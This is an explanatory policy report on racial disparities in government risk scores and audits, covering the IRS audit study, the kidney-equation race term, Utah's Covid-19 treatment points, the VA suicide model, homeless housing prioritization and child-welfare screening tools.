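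Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analyzed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighborhood. The method multiplies the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which gives 288 to 88, or a 77% probability that the taxpayer is Black.

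This assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated within each race, which is not quite true. The team got similar results using neighborhood alone, and also checked the probabilities against voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Researchers can learn much more from the method about averages than about individuals, since only 4.4% of taxpayers had a 90% or higher probability of being Black.

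The team then estimated the audit gap in two ways. One splits each return between the groups by probability, so a return with a 77% probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This gives an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same names and neighborhoods.

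The other method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black. The line rises 1.34 points as that probability goes from 0 to 1, which is the method's estimate of the gap. That estimate is too high if people with distinctively Black names or neighborhoods are audited more for some other reason, such as low income. The North Carolina records showed both errors, each in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between the two figures. Black taxpayers were therefore audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

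### Where the audit gap comes from

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that averaged $2,122 in 2014.

| Taxpayers | Share the IRS audited | Gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 to 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.44% | 1.95 to 2.89 points |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10 to 0.18 points |

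The IRS audits people who claim the earned income tax credit far more often than other taxpayers, a policy that dates from a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit in return for tougher enforcement. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but by the team's main calculation this explains only about a fifth of the overall racial gap in audit rates. About 70% comes from the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants. These shares depend on the method of calculation, but the difference among claimants is important in every version. It was especially large among unmarried men with dependents, where the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for non-Black men.

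Elzayn and colleagues tested whether the IRS audited Black claimants more often simply because they underreported more. They pooled nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns, which reveal errors among people whom the IRS's software would never have selected. Black claimants did tend to underreport larger amounts, but among people who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

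The team used the same audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. A model built to find wrongly claimed credits, the aim of the main IRS program for these taxpayers, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants. A model built to find the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often. The people who owed the most were typically business owners who reported so little income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns more often included children the taxpayer was not allowed to claim, which inflates the credit itself.

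Most of the disparity came from the choice of which outcome to predict, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. The quality of the predictions may also have contributed. The gap was larger than differences in wrongly claimed credits would imply, perhaps because the custody and parentage records that the software uses to judge claims are less predictive for Black families.

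A Black taxpayer who sued over this would probably lose. The IRS did not use race, Title VI does not bind federal agencies, and the agency can explain its target without mentioning race. Congress has long worried about wrong payments of the credit, and their share of the total rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. These audits are also cheap for the IRS, which does most of them by mail and can close one in about five hours. But the taxpayer usually has to wait for the refund until the audit is over.

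If the IRS chose audits to maximize the total unpaid tax they uncover, it would find more money, but each audit would cost more. Black taxpayers would also make up a smaller share of those audited. The IRS could therefore adopt this target to find more money, a reason unrelated to race, if it had enough staff.

### What the IRS changed

The study led Democratic lawmakers and others to press the IRS for a fix, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. In a May 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote that the agency's early findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers were audited more than their share of the population would suggest. That September, Werfel announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some similar credits.

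Fewer such audits would shrink the gap, because most of it comes from them. But if the software still looks for wrongly claimed credits, it will probably keep selecting Black claimants more often for the remaining audits. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the IRS keeps its selection rules confidential.

### Measuring by race and deciding by race

Both checks used race with little legal risk to the agencies, because collecting racial data rarely benefits or burdens anyone. The race column that Hester and Labrecque used doesn't affect any prisoner's points. The Stanford team calculated its probabilities years after the IRS had chosen whom to audit, so no taxpayer was audited because of them.

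The tax researchers' data handling is a useful model for other agencies. Treasury economists did the steps that required names, and the rest of the team saw only anonymized results. The match with voter records took place in an isolated system that excluded political party and voting history. An agency that keeps race data away from the people who choose predictors and run the model can more easily show that race played no part in individual decisions.

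Inferred race should be subject to the same legal limits as recorded race. If the IRS used the probabilities to balance its audits, it would be classifying people by race, and doing so inaccurately, since the man with a 77% probability might be white.

Agencies can run into legal trouble when they act on the disparities they measure. The First Step Act orders the Justice Department to reduce the disparities it finds in PATTERN, but under the department's 2026 opinion on hiring tests, even a neutral change is discrimination if its motive is racial. By that reasoning, the 2022 change to PATTERN's cut-offs would be open to attack because one of its stated aims was to reduce racial disparities, though its other two aims would help to defend it. Measuring crime by convictions instead of arrests would be easier to justify, because a better measure is worth having whatever its effect on the racial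 gap.

### Federal rules since 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order that had prompted the tax study. Federal agencies may still study their programs by race, but that order no longer requires them to. PATTERN's yearly check has a firmer basis because Congress required it by statute, though a review may still be late.

Rules on AI changed in the same direction. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test whether AI systems that affect people's rights produced significant disparities between demographic groups, and to mitigate any discrimination. Its April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced those rules. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight, but the memorandum dropped the specific instruction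 to test for disparities between groups. A companion memorandum covers AI that agencies buy. Whether either memorandum applies to PATTERN depends partly on whether the Bureau counts a table of points as AI.

No general federal law requires agencies to record race, but those that ask about it must use standard categories. The budget office revised these in 2024, combining the questions on race and Hispanic origin and adding a Middle Eastern or North African category, and gave agencies until 2029 to switch. This will make it harder to compare results by race from before and after the switch. A January 2025 order told agencies not to ask for gender identity on their forms, but it did not affect questions about race, and forms may still ask whether a person is male or female.

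The Justice Department has advised funding recipients to check for proxy effects, but it has also used a medical school's own simulations by race as evidence against the school. A state or local agency that measures disparities in a score should therefore record why it is doing so before it sees the results.

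## Health, housing and child welfare scores that dropped or replaced race

Since 2016, agencies have had to decide what to do about five kinds of public score that showed a racial gap or had a race term in the formula. In four of them, people who rank as needier get help, such as a drug, a kidney transplant, a counselor's call or an apartment. In the fifth, child welfare, a high score can lead to an investigation.

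### Points for race in Covid-19 treatment

In the winter of 2021–22, hospitals ran short of monoclonal antibodies, infusions that lower a Covid-19 patient's risk of a hospital stay. States had to ration them, and Utah did so with a score. FOX 13 in Salt Lake City reported that some patients qualified automatically, including residents of long-term care homes and people with severely weakened immune systems. Others collected points for illnesses, symptoms, vaccination status and age (half a point per decade, according to Fox News). Men and people who were nonwhite or Hispanic got extra points.

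The race points came from the records of more than 100,000 Utahns who had tested positive. The Washington Free Beacon (2022), a conservative news site, published a September 2021 email explaining the points. After adjusting for age, sex, symptoms, chronic illness and geography, the score's designers still found people of color 35% to 50% more likely to go to the hospital. They knew that risk scores usually leave race out, but feared that leaving it out would disadvantage people of color who were at equal risk.

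Minnesota also gave weight to race, citing federal drug regulators who had called it relevant. In December 2021 New York's health department, which did not use points, told doctors to count being nonwhite or Hispanic as a risk factor when deciding who could get scarce treatments.

Utah had stronger statistical support for a race predictor than most agencies could offer, but its score would still have faced strict scrutiny. In *Antiracist Medicine in Colorblind Courts*, the law professor Govind Persad notes that courts have several times described better health as a compelling interest, though never in a ruling that depended on it. Utah's categories would have been a larger problem because they were even broader than Harvard's. The score gave the same points to everyone who was not white, regardless of each group's rate.

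Minnesota and Utah both stopped using race to ration COVID-19 antibody treatments without going to court. Minnesota removed race on January 12, 2022, just as a conservative group challenged its rules, and gave priority to pregnant and immunocompromised patients, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022). Nine days later, Utah dropped its points for both race and male sex. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reported that America First Legal, a group founded by the former White House aide Stephen Miller, had threatened to sue over the race points but had not objected to the points for men. A spokesman said that the points for sex also raised legal concerns.

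New York kept its guidance and was sued. Judges dismissed the cases because the plaintiffs had not been denied treatment. When the Supreme Court declined to hear one of them in 2023, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Court should act quickly if any government rationed medicine by race again.

Utah's new score gave more weight to being unvaccinated and 75 or older and to certain serious conditions, according to *Utah health department amends COVID risk assessment for 'scarce' treatments*, a report by the news site KSL. It also stopped giving points for pregnancy, a predictor unrelated to race. Minnesota, which faced the same shortage, had moved pregnancy to the top of its list earlier that month.

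### Neighborhood indexes as a replacement

Other pandemic programs used a neighborhood disadvantage index, which combines census measures such as income, schooling and housing into one rank for each small area. In March 2021 California set aside 40% of its vaccine doses for the lowest-ranked quarter of its zip codes, using an index that left out race. The federal Social Vulnerability Index, which many health departments used, includes the share of minority residents. That difference could matter in court, because judges ask why an agency chose a neighborhood variable, and an agency has a harder time giving a nonracial reason for an index that includes race.

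An index also recovers only part of what a race term captures. Suppose that 5% of white patients and 7% of nonwhite patients with the same record go to the hospital, and that a quarter of all patients are nonwhite. Half of the nonwhite patients live in disadvantaged areas, as do a fifth of the white patients. Then 45% of the patients in those areas are nonwhite, compared with 17% elsewhere. A score that uses the index in place of race gives

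disadvantaged areas: 5% + 0.45 × 2% = 5.9%

other areas: 5% + 0.17 × 2% = 5.3%

The index moves the score by about half a point, while the racial difference is two points. The index raises the scores of white patients in poor areas and leaves the scores of nonwhite patients in better-off areas too low. This example assumes that the neighborhood has no effect of its own. If it does, the index is worth including regardless of how it affects the racial gap.

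Utah's figures suggest that an index would not have helped there. The 35% to 50% difference remained after the designers adjusted for a coarse measure of geography, though a finer measure might have explained more of it. Utah's race points lasted only a few months, and the state removed them during the omicron surge, so it is very hard to tell whether anyone was worse off without them.

### The race term in the kidney equation

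Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a person's kidneys work. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. Several widely used equations calculated eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result if the patient was Black, because Black people in the underlying studies had more creatinine in their blood on average at the same level of kidney function. The multiplier in the 2009 CKD-EPI equation was 1.159.

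The multiplier mattered most near 20, the level at which an adult who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant. Take a patient whose creatinine, age and sex give a value of 18:

not Black: 18

Black: 18 × 1.159 = 20.9

Under the equation, a Black patient did not start to build up waiting time until the unmultiplied value fell to 17.3. If kidney function declined by 2 units a year, that took about 16 months longer than for a non-Black patient.

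Laboratories can measure kidney function directly, unlike reoffending, so researchers could check the equations that estimate it. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) did so in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, using data from 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The usual estimates did not match measured function well, and patients' estimates reached the threshold of 20 sooner when the equation omitted the race term.

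The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list under federal law, banned kidney function equations with a race term on July 27, 2022. According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyzes transplant data, hospitals may use any formula without a race variable. Most of the profession has moved to a 2021 equation refitted without race. Its developers reported that it understated kidney function in Black people by about 3.6 units and overstated it in everyone else by about 3.9. The old equation had overstated function in Black people by 3.7 and was nearly right for others. The change therefore replaced an error that delayed care for Black patients with two errors of about the same size, one of which may delay care for other people.

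### Giving back the lost time

Banning the race term did not help Black patients who had already joined the kidney transplant list late, so from January 5, 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) required hospitals to search old records for them. A candidate qualified if a past test put their estimated kidney function above 20 with the race term but at 20 or below without it. The hospital then backdated the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. The OPTN proposal gave hospitals 365 days to do this.

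Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effects on 181,314 transplant candidates, according to HealthDay (2026). Hospitals restored waiting time to more than 21,000 Black candidates, with a median gain of 1.7 years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The average wait is three to five years. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose doctors took part in the study, reported 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates, according to HCPLive (2026). Because donated kidneys are scarce, the extra transplants probably delayed some other candidates, but the delay was spread over a much larger group.

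At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of the 274 eligible Black patients got waiting time back, including one who gained 21 years. Another 104 did not benefit because they lacked the old laboratory results they needed. Some patients had already had a transplant or left the waiting list, and nine had died.

The policy is unusual because it used race openly to undo an earlier use of race. Only Black candidates could apply, and a candidate who moved down the list could object to that. The network would have a good answer, since it could describe the same people as anyone whose past result a hospital had multiplied by the race term, without mentioning race. The policy is therefore much closer to correcting a faulty record than to adding points for a group.

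Litigation so far has come from Black patients alleging race bias. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on their proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that has long operated the transplant system. The network replied that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. Federal rules have meanwhile become more restrictive about the use of race in transplants generally. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, quotes a Medicare rule, due to take effect in July 2026, under which allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race."

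### The federal rule on clinical tools

Hospitals that use race in a risk score are now subject to 45 CFR 92.210. This regulation implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programs, and it covers every "patient care decision support tool." According to the Federal Register (2024), these tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, but not billing, scheduling or staffing systems.

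The regulation bans discrimination through such tools. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The regulation does not ban the inputs themselves. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the office that enforces the rule, uses the kidney equation as an example. A hospital could keep the race-adjusted version, but it would have to make sure that marking a patient as Black did not keep them from getting a referral or a place on the transplant list. Switching to an equation without race would be simpler. The letter adds that race is "more suspect" than age, which more often has a clinical purpose.

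The two duties apply only to tools that use a protected characteristic as an input. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness did not use race, so a hospital would not have had to look for it, but the general ban would still have applied.

Section 92.210 is still in force. A court in Mississippi struck down the gender identity provisions of the same 2024 regulation in October 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest still stands. It is unclear how strictly the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's intentions as "less clear" after the department reorganized and took down compliance material. In July 2026 HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules. That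 change doesn't affect 92.210, which covers tools that use race openly and so fits the administration's view of discrimination fairly well. The department could apply it to a score that favors Black patients as easily as to the old kidney equation.

Medicine was also moving away from race-based tools independently of the rule. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have stopped using them.

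### The veterans' suicide model

The regulation covers programs that HHS funds or runs, so it does not apply to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Since 2017 the VA has used a model called REACH VET to estimate which patients are most likely to die by suicide. Each month the model flags about one patient in a thousand, and staff review those patients' care and contact them.

White veterans die by suicide at higher rates than Black veterans, and men at higher rates than women. The first version of the Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide risk model used race and sex among its 61 predictors, along with past attempts, diagnoses and medications, and it gave white men priority. That was defensible as prediction. But the number of places is in effect fixed, so a higher score for one patient pushes another off the list, and the race weight favored the majority group. Under the color-blind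 reading of the Equal Protection Clause, that weight is as impermissible as the race points in Utah's score. It is also impermissible under the anti-subordination reading.

Public criticism of the VA's suicide risk model was mostly about women. In March 2024 Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, warned that the model used retired servicemen as its baseline and left out military sexual trauma, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

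In 2025 the VA introduced a second version of its suicide risk model. The new version removed race and ethnicity and added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), an article on Military.com. In VA screening, about one woman in three and one man in fifty report sexual trauma in the military, so that predictor carries a lot of information about sex. It is still a good choice legally and statistically, because trauma is a plausible cause of suicide and the VA would want to know about it in a man too.

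The effect of removing race is harder to assess. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new model, which uses 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors and was fitted on the records of more than 7 million veterans. With that many predictors, some of them about places, the model can probably infer much of the information that race used to supply. If so, removing race will have barely changed the model's accuracy or the racial make-up of the list. If not, the new model will flag fewer high-risk white veterans and more lower-risk Black veterans. The VA could find out by scoring the same patients with both versions and comparing the lists, without using race to select anyone.

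### Ranking homeless people for housing

Race was never an input to the scores used to decide who gets housing first. Local networks that receive federal homelessness money must rank people by need, and for years many used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. A higher score meant greater vulnerability and a better chance of permanent housing with support services.

Black people are heavily over-represented among the homeless, yet the questionnaire tended to rank them lower. *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019), by the consultancy C4 Innovations, found that people of color had lower average scores than white people, and that white single adults got priority for supportive housing more often. The pattern did not hold among families. The questions are a likely cause, since many cover things people may not tell a stranger, or count diagnoses that depend on having seen a doctor.

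Localities could not just add points for race. *Advancing Racial Equity through Assessments and Prioritization*, guidance written in 2020 for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), warned that no protected class could be the "sole basis" for housing decisions. The Fair Housing Act is stricter than that wording, because it forbids discrimination even when race is only one of several reasons, as in the case of the Brooklyn complex that reserved apartments by race. At least one consultant went further than the guidance. According to Focus Strategies, another consultancy, a "roadmap" for Montgomery County recommended redesigning its scoring "using race/ethnicity as a risk factor for homelessness."

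In *Changes to Coordinated Entry Prioritization to Support and Respond to COVID-19*, HUD advised localities to look at the factors underlying race by prioritizing vulnerabilities created by inequities in other systems. Localities also had to publish their criteria, as HUD explained in a separate answer to local networks.

Seattle and King County tried this. In late 2017, the share of white families among those referred to housing rose with each extra point on the VI-SPDAT. A working group went through the data the county already had and looked for questions that white people and people of color answered differently and that also related to vulnerability. It defined vulnerability as the likelihood of coming to harm or dying while homeless, or of being unable to find and keep a home without help. For families, it moved points from the VI-SPDAT and from time spent homeless to four other facts:

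- children of 12 or under are left unsupervised
- children help with childcare
- the caregiver was once in foster care
- someone in the household is pregnant

Moving a single point from one question to another can substantially change the gap between racial groups' average scores. Suppose 40% of white families and 20% of Black families answer yes to one question, and the proportions are reversed for another. A point for answering yes to the first question adds 0.2 points more to white families' average score than to Black families'. If the county moves the point to the second question, it adds 0.2 points more to Black families' average.

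The county's method has an obvious legal weakness because the group selected questions partly for their racial effect, which is close to what the Justice Department's 2025 memorandum calls an unlawful proxy. The county has a decent defense, since each question also had to relate to vulnerability, but it would be stronger if the group had started with vulnerability and looked at race afterward.

Nobody could say whether the new formula was more accurate because the VI-SPDAT, unlike an unemployment model, was never fitted to a recorded outcome. Its score adds up answers that its developers thought important. King County's definition, by contrast, names events that a county could count, such as deaths. The group planned to review the racial effects every month and eventually to replace the questionnaire. Its developer, OrgCode, announced in early 2021 that it would phase the tool out.

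### Child welfare in Allegheny County and Oregon

When someone calls a child abuse hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have seen a score from 1 to 20. It uses the family's records from child welfare, jails, public benefits and other county services to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

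The county left race out of its risk score after the developers tested it and found that it added little accuracy, even though Black children there entered foster care at a much higher rate than white children. It did not replace race with another variable, and probably did not need to, because its other records already contained much of the same information. Black families in the county are more often poor, and poor families have more contact with public services.

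The racial gap therefore remained. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that if screeners had always followed the tool, the share of Black children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The actual gap was 9 points, because screeners often overruled the tool. A later study, by a team that included two of the tool's developers, found that the tool had narrowed the racial gap in removals among the cases the county investigated. Both findings can be right, since the first study compares the screeners' decisions with the tool's recommendations and the second compares the county before and after it adopted the tool.

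Removal from home is a decision by the child welfare system, not a record of harm to a child. A model that predicts removal well will therefore repeat any bias in those decisions, even if it leaves out race.

Oregon introduced a similar child welfare screening tool in 2018, and its analysts used race data to adjust the results so that errors would fall more evenly across groups. This was recalibration or something close to it, which few lawyers would defend in a government risk score today. No court had to consider it. In 2022 the state told its hotline staff to stop using the tool at the end of June, saying that it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. It replaced the tool with Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that call screeners answer themselves. It is unclear whether the change reduced those disparities. A checklist is much easier to explain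 to a family than a model with a racial correction, but it depends more on the screener's judgment.

### What the cases share

| Score | How it used race | What the agency did instead | What followed for the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Covid-19 score | Points for being nonwhite or Hispanic | More weight on age and illness | Unclear |
| Kidney equation | Multiplied the result for Black patients | An equation without race, and restored waiting time | More transplants for Black candidates |
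| REACH VET | A weight that favored white veterans | Added trauma and partner violence | Unclear |
| VI-SPDAT in King County | Not an input | Moved points to other questions, chosen with race data | The county meant to check monthly |
| Allegheny's tool | Tried, then left out | Nothing | A gap that screeners partly closed |
| Oregon's tool | Adjusted results by race | A checklist | Unclear |

Agencies changed their scores because of threatened lawsuits, medical research and bad publicity, and none did so because it lost in court. The changes came fastest where the legal risk was clearest. Minnesota and Utah dropped their race points within days of a challenge, while the kidney equation stayed in use through years of criticism from doctors.

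The agencies also differed in how well they understood why race predicted the outcome. The VA and King County could identify factors that put women or Black families at risk and ask about them directly. The transplant network did not need a substitute, because the error was in an estimate that laboratories could check. Utah had the strongest evidence that race improved its predictions but knew the least about why, so it had nothing to replace the race points with when it removed them.
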